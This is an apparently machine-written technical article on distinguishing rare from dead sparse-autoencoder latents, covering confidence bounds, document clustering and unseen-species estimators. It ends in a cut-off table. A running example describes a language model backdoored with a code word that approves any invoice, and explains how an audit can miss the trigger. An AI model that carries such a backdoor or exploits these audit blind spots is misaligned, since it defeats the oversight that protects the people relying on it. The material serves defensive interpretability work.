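# Telling rare features from dead ones in sparse autoencoders

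## Sparse autoencoders and what a silent latent can mean

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It represents that activity as a sum of a few parts drawn from a very long list. Researchers call each entry on the list a latent and hope that it responds to one concept, such as a language, a person's name, or a kind of programming error. After training, they run text through both networks and count how often each latent responds. Some never do. A count of zero can mean that the latent is broken, or that it works but detects something the text did not contain.

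### Why researchers decompose activations

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer it turns every token into a list of numbers, the activation vector, which later layers use to predict what comes next. The simplest way to study the vector is to take one of its numbers, called a neuron, and look for the inputs that make it large. This often fails because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to Korean text, HTTP requests, academic citations and English dialogue, so an observer can infer very little about the input from a high value on that neuron.

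Researchers therefore study directions in the space of activation vectors instead of single neurons. A feature is a concept or property that the studied model represents, and researchers work on the assumption that each feature has its own direction. The activation vector is then roughly the sum of the directions of the features present, each scaled by the feature's strength. Most work on sparse autoencoders starts from this assumption, although it does not always hold. For example, some models seem to place the days of the week on a circle, which no single direction can capture.

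A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ directions at right angles to one another, but the number that can be nearly at right angles grows exponentially with $n$. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) proposed that networks use these nearly perpendicular directions to represent more features than they have dimensions, which is called superposition. Superposition causes interference, meaning that when one feature is present, others look slightly present too.

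*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example of when superposition causes little interference. Three feature directions lie in a plane at 120 degrees to one another, so the dot product of any two is $-\tfrac12$. Features take only values of zero or more. The readout for a feature is the dot product of the activation vector with that feature's direction, with negative results replaced by zero. If only the first feature is present, with strength $t$, the dot products are $t$, $-t/2$ and $-t/2$, so the readout is exactly right. If two are present at strength $t$, each reads as $t/2$. If all three are present at strength $t$, they cancel, and the activation vector is zero, just as it is when no feature is present.

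So sharing works as long as features seldom coincide. If each of the three occurs independently on one token in a thousand, two or more coincide on about three tokens in a million. Rare features are therefore the easiest to pack in, and a language model has many of them to represent. Elhage and colleagues point out that language models have information about people with only a modest public presence, whose names presumably make up less than one token in a million. If superposition is right, a good list of latents should contain many that hardly ever respond. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) stresses that superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models, since polysemantic neurons can also arise in other ways.

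### Encoder, activation rule, decoder and loss

Let $x$ be an activation vector of $n$ numbers and $M$ the number of latents, with $M$ much larger than $n$. In the notation of Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, the autoencoder computes

$$\pi(x) = W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}, \qquad f(x) = \sigma(\pi(x)), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

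The first formula is the encoder. For latent $i$, it takes the dot product of $x$ with one row of $W_{\text{enc}}$, the latent's encoder direction, and adds a constant. The result, $\pi_i$, is the pre-activation, a score for how well the vector matches that latent. The activation rule $\sigma$ then sets most scores to zero, and a latent fires on a token when its resulting value $f_i$ is above zero. Each latent also has a decoder direction, which is one column of $W_{\text{dec}}$. The decoder multiplies each firing latent's decoder direction by $f_i$ and adds the results to get $\hat{x}$, which should be close to $x$. The encoder direction, used for detection, and the decoder direction, used for reconstruction, are both stored in the weights even if the latent never fires.

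Three activation rules are common:

- ReLU: $f_i = \max(0, \pi_i)$, so a latent fires whenever its score is positive.
- TopK: the $K$ highest scores on the token survive and all others become zero.
- JumpReLU: $f_i = \pi_i$ if $\pi_i > \theta_i$ and zero otherwise, where training sets a separate activation threshold $\theta_i$ for each latent.

The choice of activation function affects any count of silent latents, because under TopK a latent with a high score is still set to zero when $K$ others score higher.

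Training adjusts the weights to make a loss small, on average, over a very large number of tokens:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\, S(f(x)).$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes using many latents at once, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of that penalty. ReLU autoencoders usually take $S$ to be the sum of the latents' values, the L1 penalty. The L1 penalty needs a further constraint, typically that decoder directions have length one. Without it, training could shrink every value, lengthen the decoder directions to compensate, and lower the penalty without making fewer latents fire. JumpReLU autoencoders penalize the number of firing latents directly. TopK autoencoders need no penalty because $K$ already fixes that number.

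A sparse autoencoder learns latents that reduce reconstruction error. They may or may not match features of the model, because nothing in the loss refers to concepts. For this reason, *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) uses "latent" only for the autoencoder's units and "feature" only for what the model represents. Earlier papers tend to use "feature" for both, so their "dead features" are dead latents.

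### Width, L0, density and the observation window

The width of an autoencoder is $M$, the number of latents in its dictionary. Its L0 is the average number of latents that fire per token. The density of a latent, or its firing frequency, is the fraction of tokens on which it fires:

$$\hat{\rho}_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[f_i(x_t) > 0\right].$$

The $N$ tokens in this sum are the observation window. Describing a window requires both its size and its source, because the same latent can have very different densities on legal contracts and on chat logs. For instance, *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) computes densities for some of its autoencoders over 100 million tokens of C4, a public collection of web text.

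The densities of all latents add up to the L0 measured on the same window, so the average density is L0 divided by the dictionary's width. A dictionary of one million latents with an L0 of 100 has an average density of one in 10,000. A wider dictionary with the same L0 has a lower average density.

A silent latent does not fire in a stated window. A dead latent fires on no input that the model could realistically receive. A rare latent does fire on real inputs, but so seldom that an ordinary window may miss it. Published work often does not distinguish between these. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, count a latent as dead if it has not fired in 10 million tokens. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark built on artificial data, counts a latent as dead if it never fires on the evaluation set. Both definitions describe silent latents. Barez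 and colleagues also count latents that fire "extremely rarely" as dead. They suggest 0.01% of tokens as a possible cutoff, but advise varying it with the setting. Such a cutoff is a frequency floor, a density below which a study calls a latent dead even though it has fired. In the million-latent dictionary above, a floor of 0.01% would equal the average density.

### Four ways to find nothing

Suppose a firm uses a language model to check invoices, and the model has learned in training to approve any payment, whatever the amount, when the document contains the code word "marblewick". An auditor who doesn't know the code word trains a sparse autoencoder on the model and runs 10 million tokens of ordinary business text through the model and autoencoder. The auditor looks for a latent connected with improper approvals and finds none.

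The auditor's silent latent may be dead. Under ReLU or JumpReLU, latent $i$ is dead if $\pi_i(x)$ stays at or below its threshold (zero for ReLU) for every activation vector $x$ that the model produces on realistic input. As long as the encoder direction is not zero, a vector far enough along that direction would push the score over the threshold, but the model may never produce such a vector. Whether a latent is dead therefore depends on the model as well as the latent's own weights. Latents die for several reasons; *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points to layers where some dimensions carry large, near-constant values on every token. A dead latent would stay at zero even if the auditor fed the model a document full of marblewicks, so it has no bearing on the hidden reaction.

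A second possibility is that the latent works and responds to "marblewick", but the word never appeared in the window. If the word occurs once in a billion tokens of business text, a window of 10 million tokens has about a 1% chance of containing it. The latent's count is zero, like the dead latent's, although one sentence containing the word would make it fire. The auditor cannot write that sentence without knowing the word. A larger window helps only if its text comes from a source that contains the word. If the word appears only in one supplier's invoices, adding news articles will not help.

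It is also possible that the model has a feature for the word and the dictionary has no latent for it. This is a missing feature. Shi and colleagues note that the width of a dictionary is a choice, while the number of features in the model is unknown, so nothing guarantees enough latents to go round. A rough calculation suggests which features lose out. Suppose a feature is present on a fraction $p$ of tokens with strength $a$, and its direction barely overlaps with the others. Leaving it out adds about $a^2$ to the squared error on those tokens. Giving it a latent costs $\lambda$ on the same tokens, under a penalty on the number of firing latents. The average gain from including it is about

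$$p\,(a^2 - \lambda).$$

With unlimited width, every feature with $a^2 > \lambda$ would be worth a latent, however rare. With limited width, features with small $p$ are among the last to get one. When "marblewick" does occur, its contribution to the activation vector ends up in the reconstruction error $x - \hat{x}$, or gets spread over latents with similar directions, perhaps including one for unusual compound nouns. The auditor could inspect all $M$ latents, including the silent ones, and find none for "marblewick". *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) describes its own set of latents for a commercial model as incomplete.

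The last possibility is that the model splits the code word into "marble" and "wick", represents each with an ordinary feature, and represents "this is an invoice" with another. Later layers combine the three features to produce the approval. Barez and colleagues call this a circuit, meaning a set of connected components or features that together produce a behavior. At the layer under study, no single direction represents the code word, so even a perfect dictionary would have no latent for it. Every latent involved may have fired thousands of times in the auditor's window. A table of densities would not show that their combination is new, because it lists each latent separately.

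The autoencoder can make this case less clear. Shi and colleagues observe that representing a conjunction with one latent takes fewer firings than using separate latents for its parts, so training may create a "marblewick" latent even where the model has only the parts. Two autoencoders trained on the same model could therefore differ in whether they give the auditor a silent latent to investigate.

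### What a wrong reading costs

A dead latent wastes capacity during training. In a model whose activation vectors have 4,096 numbers, each latent has 8,193 parameters (an encoder direction, a decoder direction and a constant), and a dead latent's parameters contribute nothing to the reconstruction. Developers therefore have good reason to revive dead latents. Bricken and colleagues periodically look for latents that have stopped firing and reset their encoder weights to match inputs that the autoencoder represents poorly. Gao and colleagues add a term to the loss that trains the latents they count as dead on whatever the reconstruction has left out. Both procedures select latents because they have not fired, without being able to tell why. They recover capacity when a latent is dead, but if it is a working "marblewick" latent whose word has not appeared for a while, they may overwrite the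 one detector that the auditor needed.

For safety, the serious mistake is to record that a model lacks a dangerous feature or behavior when it has it. Elhage and colleagues argue that a complete list of a model's features would be a powerful tool for showing that the model will never do certain things, such as deliberately deceive. A dead latent does no harm to such a list, but the other three situations do, and each needs a different remedy. If the window missed a concept, the remedy is different text or more of it. If the dictionary lacks a feature, the remedy is a better dictionary or a study of the reconstruction error. If common features combine to produce the behavior, someone has to trace how they interact, which neither more text nor more latents will do.

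Even a complete list would not settle the matter. Elhage and colleagues note that a model which represents the world will have to represent bad behavior too, so the presence of a "deception" feature proves little. Templeton and colleagues likewise distinguish knowing about lies from telling them. Elhage and colleagues consider it more useful to claim that such features take no part in particular circuits. For the invoice model, that would mean showing that no code word, whether or not the dictionary has a latent for it, can affect the decision to approve a payment.

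## What zero firings in a sample can prove about one latent

Suppose the auditor of the invoice model runs 10 million tokens of business text and one chosen latent never fires. This rules out high densities, but it does not show that the latent's density is zero. A latent that fires on one token in a thousand should have fired about 10,000 times. The usual way to find the highest plausible density starts by treating every token as a separate trial.

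### The rule of three

Let $p$ be the latent's true density in the source of the text, which the auditor does not know, and $n$ the number of tokens in the observation window. Assume for now that tokens are independent, so that a firing on one token makes a firing on another neither more nor less likely. The latent stays off on a single token with probability $1-p$, and on all $n$ tokens with probability

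$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-np}.$$

The approximation is very close when $p$ is small. The expected number of firings is $np$. A latent expected to fire once has a 37% chance of never firing in the sample, and one expected to fire three times has a 5% chance.

To get an upper bound, the auditor looks for the density at which silence would have had exactly a 5% chance. Solving $(1-p)^n = 0.05$ gives

$$p_U = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

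At any density above $p_U$, zero firings would have been less than 5% likely, so the auditor rejects those densities and keeps the range from zero to $p_U$. The approximation $3/n$ is called the rule of three and is best known in medicine. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who had seen no complications in more than 30 operations and might conclude that there was no risk.

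| Window (tokens) | 95% upper bound on density | Chance that a latent of density $10^{-7}$ stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | $3.0\times10^{-5}$ | 99% |
| 10 million | $3.0\times10^{-7}$ | 37% |
| 102 million | $2.9\times10^{-8}$ | 0.004% |

The latent in the last column works equally well in all three windows, but it will almost certainly not fire in the smallest window and will almost certainly fire at least once in the largest.

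A latent with a density at the bound of $3\times10^{-7}$ would fire about 300,000 times while a model processes a trillion tokens. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) inverts the formula to give the number of trials without a success needed to support the claim that $p$ is below some tolerance $\varepsilon$. At the 5% error level, that number is $\ln(0.05)/\ln(1-\varepsilon)$, or about $3/\varepsilon$. A tolerance of one in a billion therefore requires about three billion tokens without a firing, and no finite number is enough for a tolerance of zero.

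Counting firings also cannot distinguish between very small densities. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, point out that when a probability is far below $1/n$, the sample average is almost always zero, whether the true value is $10^{-10}$ or $10^{-20}$. They study methods that estimate such probabilities better than plain sampling does, for instance by searching for inputs that cause the rare event.

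### The Clopper–Pearson interval

The rule of three is a special case of the Clopper–Pearson interval, which also covers latents that fire a few times. Let $X$ be the number of firings and $\alpha$ the error rate the auditor will accept, such as 0.05. The one-sided upper bound is the density $p_U$ at which $X$ or fewer firings would have probability $\alpha$:

$$\Pr\left[\,\text{Binomial}(n, p_U) \le X\,\right] = \alpha,$$

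where $\text{Binomial}(n, p_U)$ is the number of firings in $n$ independent tokens at density $p_U$. For a silent latent, $X$ is zero and the left side is the chance of no firings at all. The equation becomes $(1-p_U)^n=\alpha$, which gives $1-\alpha^{1/n}$, the exact form of the rule of three. The two-sided interval allows an error of only $\alpha/2$ at each end. As Thulin (2013) shows in *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion*, its upper end after zero events is $1-(\alpha/2)^{1/n}$. At 95% confidence this is about $3.7/n$, so two analysts can report different bounds for the same silence.

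Introductory courses usually teach a different interval, $\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, where $\hat p$ is the observed frequency. With no firings, $\hat p$ is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point at zero. *SignalCount* (2026), which describes a service for estimating how many records match a query, rejects such an interval because it would imply a certainty that the sample cannot support, and instead uses a 90% version of the rule of three, $2.303/n$. *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Intervals for Naive Rare-Event Estimators* (2023) distinguishes textbook intervals from Clopper–Pearson, which is valid for any $n$ and $p$. Thulin notes that this guarantee makes the interval wider than approximate ones, and that its coverage is often higher than the stated 95%.

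If the auditor's latent fires once in 10 million tokens, the two-sided 95% interval for its density runs from about $2.5\times10^{-9}$ to $5.6\times10^{-7}$. The ends differ by a factor of more than 200, so the density is still very uncertain. But the latent is certainly not dead, because it has fired on a real input. Zero firings cannot prove with the same certainty that a latent is dead, however large the sample.

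### Clustering and effective sample size

Tokens are not independent, because words related to a document's subject tend to recur within it. In *Empirical Estimates of Adaptation*, Church split Associated Press articles into halves and counted how often a word appeared in each. In the 1990 articles, "Noriega" appeared in the second half of 0.79% of all articles, but in the second half of 71% of those that had used it in the first. If the halves were independent, the two figures would be about equal. Words with specific content repeated much more than others of similar frequency. "Kennedy" and "except" were about equally common, but "Kennedy" appeared in the second half of 27% of the articles that had used it in the first, compared with 5% for "except". The tendency to repeat depended very little on how rare a word was.

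A latent's firings cluster too. Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026), in *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, measured how many consecutive tokens a latent stays on after it starts firing, in five language models. The runs generally get longer from the early layers to the later ones. Most of this increase disappeared when they shuffled the token positions within each sequence, which keeps every latent's frequency the same, so more frequent firing in later layers does not explain most of it. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, found that after a latent fires, the model's activation vectors stay aligned with its decoder direction for some time. The alignment lasts longer in natural documents than in text assembled from sentences of different documents, and it varies widely between latents. *Priors in Time* (2025) argues that the usual training objective for sparse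 autoencoders wrongly assumes independence over time as well.

It is safer to count documents, because correcting only for runs of neighboring tokens would not be enough. According to *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026), latents for concepts commonly fire at scattered positions across a context.

Suppose a latent has density $2\times10^{-7}$, documents have 1,000 tokens, and the latent fires on 20 tokens of every document it responds to. In a sample of 10 million tokens, it fires twice on average. If tokens were independent, the chance of zero firings would be $e^{-2}$, or 14%. But the firings come in groups of 20, so the latent responds to only one document in 100,000. The sample holds 10,000 documents, so the expected number that activate the latent is 0.1, and the true chance of zero firings is $e^{-0.1}$, or 90%.

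In general, let documents have $\ell$ tokens and let the latent fire on an average of $m$ tokens in the documents it responds to. It then responds to a fraction $q = p\ell/m$ of documents. The window contains $n/\ell$ documents, and the chance of silence is

$$(1-q)^{n/\ell} \approx e^{-np/m}.$$

This is the formula for independent tokens with $n$ replaced by the effective sample size $n/m$, the number of independent tokens that would be equally informative. In the example, 10 million tokens are as informative as 500,000 independent ones, so the upper bound on density rises from $3\times10^{-7}$ to $6\times10^{-6}$.

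The auditor cannot measure $m$ for a latent that has never fired. One option is to borrow a value from rare latents that have fired, assuming the silent one behaves like them. Another is to directly bound the fraction of documents in which the latent fires. If it fires in none of 10,000 sampled documents, the bound is $3/10{,}000$, or 0.03%, whatever the value of $m$. Since a latent can at most fire on every token of a document, 0.03% is also a bound on its density. This bound is a thousand times weaker than the rule of three applied to tokens, but it requires no assumption about clustering within documents.

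For the invoice model, the fraction of documents in which the latent fires is probably more useful, because one invoice with the code word leads to one improper payment, however many of its tokens make the latent fire. The documents still have to be independent, so if half of them are monthly copies of the same few contracts, 10,000 is too high a count of independent documents.

### Correcting for many latents

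So far the auditor has chosen one latent before looking at its count. To check a whole dictionary, the auditor needs a bound that holds for every silent latent at once. Suppose a dictionary has 33.5 million latents ($2^{25}$), all with a density just above $3\times10^{-7}$. In a window of 10 million independent tokens, each has almost a 5% chance of silence, so nearly 1.7 million of them will be silent. The rule of three would give each silent latent an upper bound of $3\times10^{-7}$, which is below its true density.

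The Bonferroni correction deals with this by dividing the allowed error among the latents. With $M$ latents, each gets an error rate of $\alpha/M$. The chance that at least one bound fails cannot exceed the sum of the separate chances, which is $\alpha$, even if latents tend to fire together. Colombi, Beraha and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design*, give the corrected rule of three as

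$$\frac{\ln(M/\alpha)}{n}.$$

For 33.5 million latents and $\alpha=0.05$, the logarithm is 20.3, so the bound at 10 million tokens rises from $3\times10^{-7}$ to about $2\times10^{-6}$. The increase is small for so many latents because the bound grows only with the logarithm of their number.

Colombi and colleagues warn that a bound corrected only for the latents that turned out to be silent fails more often than it should, because the choice of latents depends on the data. For example, suppose 1,000 latents fire independently, each with density $5.8/n$. Each has a 0.3% chance of silence, so a typical window has about three silent latents. Correcting for three gives a bound of $\ln(3/0.05)/n$, or $4.1/n$, which is below the true density. The bound is too low in any window with a few silent latents, and about 95% of windows have at least one, so a method that should fail 5% of the time fails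 about 95% of the time. Correcting for all 1,000 latents, including those that fired and need no such bound, gives $9.9/n$, which is safely above the true density.

Other methods can improve only slightly on this bound. Colombi and colleagues prove that no bound valid for every possible set of densities can be of smaller order than $\ln(K/\alpha)/n$, where $K$ is the number of categories that never appeared. They also construct bounds that come close to this limit by using the observed counts to replace $M$ with a smaller effective number. But the gain is small. If one million of the 33.5 million latents are silent, $\ln(K/\alpha)$ is 16.8, while $\ln(M/\alpha)$ for the whole dictionary is 20.3.

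A bound on silent latents has to account for clustering and the number of latents together. Colombi and colleagues record only whether a category is present in each sampled unit, such as whether a tumor carries a certain mutation, and the same approach works for latents in documents. With 10,000 documents and 33.5 million latents, the Bonferroni bound allows a silent latent to fire in up to 0.2% of documents. If it fires 20 times in each of those documents, its density could be as high as $4\times10^{-5}$. The average density in a dictionary with an L0 of 100 is only $3\times10^{-6}$. A guarantee for all silent latents at once is therefore nearly useless, because it allows any of them to be more than ten times as active as the average latent.

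### The probability that a silent latent is dead

A 95% bound comes from a method that, over many repeated windows, gives a bound above the true density 95% of the time. This is different from a 95% probability that this latent's density lies below the bound. Call a latent dead if it never fires on text from the sampled source. To find the probability that this latent is dead, the auditor needs a prior, which is an assumption made before seeing the count about how many latents are dead and how often the live ones fire.

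Let $d$ be the share of dead latents and $g(n)$ the average chance that a live latent stays silent for $n$ tokens. A dead latent is always silent, so Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{dead}\mid\text{silent}) = \frac{d}{d+(1-d)\,g(n)}.$$

Suppose half the latents are dead. Let the live ones have densities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-4}$, spread log-uniformly, so that each factor of ten in this range contains the same number of latents. Then

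$$g(n) = \frac{1}{\ln 10^5}\int_{10^{-9}}^{10^{-4}} e^{-np}\,\frac{dp}{p}.$$

For 10 million independent tokens, $g(n)$ is about 0.35, because live latents with densities well below $10^{-7}$ usually stay silent and two of the five factors of ten lie below that density. The probability that a silent latent is dead is therefore $0.5/(0.5+0.5\times0.35)$, or 74%. If the latent stays silent for a billion independent tokens, $g(n)$ falls to 0.019 and the probability that it is dead rises to 98%.

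These percentages depend heavily on the assumptions. The next table changes one at a time.

| Assumption | Dead, given silence over 10 million tokens | Dead, given silence over 1 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Half dead, live densities log-uniform from $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-4}$ | 74% | 98% |
| Only 10% dead | 24% | 85% |
| 90% dead | 96% | 99.8% |
| Log-uniform range extended down to $10^{-12}$ | 63% | 74% |
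| Live densities spread evenly from $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-4}$, not log-uniformly | 99.9% | over 99.99% |
| Firings in groups of 20 per document | 62% | 82% |

Most of the disagreement comes from how many live latents the auditor thinks have densities below $1/n$. An even spread puts 90% of them above $10^{-5}$, where they would almost certainly fire within 10 million tokens, so zero firings look like strong evidence that a latent is dead. If the range extends down to $10^{-12}$, many live latents would be silent even over a billion tokens. The auditor cannot tell from the silent latent which assumption is right. The densities of latents that do fire provide some help, since researchers can use them to estimate how many silent latents would fire in a larger sample.

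Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, found the same sensitivity in a medical example in which none of 167 patients reacted badly to a new drug. They tried a family of the "noninformative" priors that statisticians often use, which are supposed to have little effect on the result, and got 95% upper limits on the risk that ranged from nearly zero to 1.8%. They recommend building the prior from what is already known. Using the risk of an older drug of the same kind, they got a limit of 0.11%.

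They also warn against using an upper bound as an estimate. Smith's newborn daughter was the first child to test positive in an experimental screening program, after about 13,000 correct negative results. The rule of three puts the test's false-positive rate at no more than $3/13{,}000$. Using that bound as the rate gave a 1.8% probability that the child had the disorder. Averaging over all the rates that remained plausible, based on a prior informed by medical experts, gave 5.3%. The upper bound seemed cautious, but using it made the disorder look less likely. An auditor could make the same mistake with an alarm that goes off when a normally silent latent fires. Using $3/n$ as the false-alarm rate would make a real warning too easy to dismiss.

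### The limit to the sampled distribution

Every bound and probability above holds only for the source the text was sampled from. For this reason, Wu and Hilton define the probability of a rare output relative to a stated input distribution. They note that inputs that are very rare in training can become much more common when the distribution changes, especially if someone deliberately chooses inputs to make a model misbehave.

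The auditor can adjust the bound if documents in actual use are similar to those in the sampled source. If no document is more than $R$ times as likely in actual use as in the sampled source, the latent fires on at most $R$ times as large a fraction of documents, so the bound must be multiplied by $R$. This ratio can be well above one even for a single news agency in consecutive years. In Church's counts, the name "Aristide" appeared in the second half of 0.06% of Associated Press articles in 1990 and 0.35% in 1991, almost six times as often.

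No such adjustment works for documents that the sampled source never produces. If these documents make up a fraction $w$ of the text in actual use, the latent might fire on every token in them, so its density could be as high as about $w+3/n$. If $w$ is 0.1%, the bound stays at about one token in a thousand, however much more text the auditor draws from the old source. Invoices containing "marblewick" may be such documents, and someone who knows the word can put it in every invoice they send.

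## Estimating how many silent latents would fire in a larger sample

The number of latents that have fired only once or twice can help estimate how many silent ones would fire in more text. Ecologists have long studied the same problem with species. In the early 1940s, the naturalist Alexander Corbet spent two years trapping butterflies in Malaya. He caught 118 species once, 74 twice and 44 three times, and asked the statistician R. A. Fisher how many new species he would catch in another two years (Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu, 2015, *Estimating the number of unseen species*).

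The auditor should count the documents in which each latent fires, not the tokens, because firings cluster within documents. If every rare latent fires on 20 tokens of each document it responds to, a latent found in one document has a token count of 20. No rare latent would have a count of one, and the formulas below would wrongly give an estimate of zero latents missed by the window. Eriksson (2026) similarly argues in *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited* that, when trapping butterflies, separate days are more plausibly independent than separate specimens are.

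Suppose the auditor has a dictionary of 16,384 latents and a window of $D = 10{,}000$ documents. Let $f_k$ now stand for the number of latents that fire in exactly $k$ documents. Assume that the latents' document frequencies are log-uniform, with $K = 1{,}000$ latents for every factor of $e$ (about 2,300 for every factor of ten), from latents that fire in every document down to ones far rarer than one in 10,000. The expected counts are then

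$$E[f_k] = \int_0^1 \binom{D}{k} q^k (1-q)^{D-k}\,\frac{K}{q}\,dq = \frac{K}{k}.$$

About 1,000 latents fire in exactly one document, 500 in two and 333 in three. 9,788 latents fire at least once, which leaves 6,596 silent. Real dictionaries may look different. Density is roughly proportional to one over a latent's rank in the dictionaries that Ayonrinde (2024) analyzed in *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders*. That relationship would put more latents in each lower tenfold range of density, but it fits the rarest latents poorly.

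### Good–Turing and the next document

*The Population Frequencies of Species and the Estimation of Population Parameters* (Good, 1953) credits Alan Turing with the central formula for estimating how common rare species are. It implies that the next animal caught will belong to a new species with probability of about $f_1$, the number of species caught exactly once, divided by the number of animals already caught. A document can make several new latents fire at once, so for latents the same ratio, with documents in place of animals, estimates the expected number of new latents in the next document, which can exceed one. *A Good-Turing estimator for feature allocation models* (Ayed et al., 2019) derives this version.

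Removing one document from the window shows why the ratio works. The latents that fall silent are those that fired only in that document. There are $f_1$ such latents across all $D$ documents, so each document contributes an average of $f_1/D$ latents that fire in no other document. In the example this is $1{,}000/10{,}000 = 0.1$, or one new latent for every ten further documents.

Ayed and colleagues suggest sampling until this estimate falls below a chosen threshold. If frequencies are log-uniform, $f_1$ stays at 1,000 as the window grows, so the auditor would need a million documents before the estimate fell to one new latent per thousand documents.

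### Chao1 and the number of rare latents

The Good–Turing figure of 0.1 is an estimate of the sum of the silent latents' document frequencies, and it does not determine how many latents contribute to that sum. There could be 1,000 that each fire in one document in 10,000, or many more that fire less often.

The statistician Anne Chao found a lower bound on the number, which she and a colleague review in *Thirty years of progeny from Chao's inequality* (Chao and Colwell, 2017). Let $\lambda_i$ be the number of documents in the window in which latent $i$ should fire on average. For rare latents the count is close to a Poisson variable, so the expected numbers with zero, one and two documents are

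$$E[f_0] = \sum_i e^{-\lambda_i}, \qquad E[f_1] = \sum_i \lambda_i e^{-\lambda_i}, \qquad E[f_2] = \tfrac12 \sum_i \lambda_i^2 e^{-\lambda_i}.$$

Take the sums over live latents only, so that $f_0$ here excludes the dead ones. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that the square of the middle sum is at most the product of the other two sums (without the factor of one half). Replacing expected values with observed ones gives

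$$\hat f_0 = \frac{f_1^2}{2 f_2}.$$

Ecologists call this estimator Chao1. When the data are presence or absence in sampling units such as documents, they use Chao2, which multiplies the result by $(D-1)/D$, a negligible change here. In the example, the estimate is $1{,}000^2/(2\times500) = 1{,}000$ latents.

Chao and Colwell also derive the formula from Good–Turing, which makes it clearer why the formula gives only a lower bound. The latents seen in exactly one document have an average document frequency of about $2f_2/(D f_1)$, or one in 10,000. If the silent live latents fired as often as these, it would take 1,000 of them to reach their total frequency of 0.1. But silent latents tend to be rarer than latents seen once, so there must be more of them. Chao1 is nearly exact only if the two groups have about the same average frequency. Variation among common latents hardly matters, because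 they contribute almost nothing to $f_0$, $f_1$ or $f_2$.

When firing frequencies are log-uniform, those of the silent latents span many orders of magnitude, and Chao1 is far too low. Chao's 95% confidence interval is about 850 to 1,180 latents. This narrow interval reflects only the random variation in $f_1$ and $f_2$, not the gap between Chao1's lower bound and the true number. In a window ten times as long, about 2,300 of the silent latents would fire, nearly twice the interval's upper end.

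### Good–Toulmin and a doubled window

Corbet had asked how many species would turn up in a second expedition of a certain length, not how many existed. Let $t$ be the amount of new text divided by the amount already sampled, so that $t=1$ doubles the window. A latent is silent in the old text and fires in the new with probability

$$e^{-\lambda}\left(1-e^{-t\lambda}\right) = t\,\lambda e^{-\lambda} - t^2\,\frac{\lambda^2 e^{-\lambda}}{2!} + t^3\,\frac{\lambda^3 e^{-\lambda}}{3!} - \dots$$

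Apart from the powers of $t$, each term is the probability that the latent fires in exactly one, two or three documents of the old window. Adding over all latents and replacing expected counts with observed ones gives the estimator that Good and Toulmin published in 1956:

$$\hat U(t) = t f_1 - t^2 f_2 + t^3 f_3 - \dots$$

For a doubled window, the forecast is $f_1 - f_2 + f_3 - \dots$, which gives 75 new species for Corbet's table. With the auditor's counts, it is $1{,}000\,(1 - \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 - \dots) = 1{,}000 \ln 2$, or about 693 latents. If frequencies are log-uniform, the forecast is $K\ln(1+t)$ new latents, so a tenfold window ($t=9$) should add $1{,}000\ln 10$, or about 2,300. The forecast exceeds Chao1's 1,000 once the window is 2.7 times its original size.

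At $t=1$, every latent that has fired adds one to the estimate if its document count is odd and subtracts one if the count is even. If latents fire independently of one another, Eriksson's error formula gives a typical error of about 100 latents in the example. Eriksson also shows that when the sample is at most doubled, no estimator can have a worst-case mean squared error less than half that of Good–Toulmin.

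### Forecasts beyond a doubling

When $t$ is larger than one, the powers of $t$ grow faster than the counts shrink. For a tripled window ($t=2$), the true answer is $1{,}000\ln3$, about 1,099. Adding the expected terms one at a time gives running totals of 2,000, 0, 2,667, −1,333, 5,067 and −5,600, with ever larger swings. The number of latents that have fired in exactly 20 documents is multiplied by $2^{20}$, so if there are 51 of them instead of the expected 50, the estimate falls by about a million. This variance makes the estimator useless, although Orlitsky and colleagues note that it is still right on average in a closely related model.

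Stopping the series after a fixed number of terms does not solve the problem, because it can leave a large systematic error. Orlitsky and colleagues observe that this error usually changes sign as the cutoff moves. They therefore choose the cutoff $L$ at random and average over the choices, so that the errors largely cancel. The smoothed estimator is

$$\hat U_L(t) = -\sum_{k\ge1} (-t)^k \Pr(L \ge k)\, f_k.$$

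For a tripled window and 10,000 documents, one of their recommended rules sets $L$ to the number of heads in five tosses of a fair coin. This changes the first five multipliers from 2, −4, 8, −16 and 32 to 1.94, −3.25, 4, −3 and 1, and sets the rest to zero. The table applies the estimators to the auditor's example. The figures after "±" are standard deviations, again for latents that fire independently.

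| Total window | New latents expected | Good–Toulmin | Smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice the original | 693 | 693 ± 100 | not needed |
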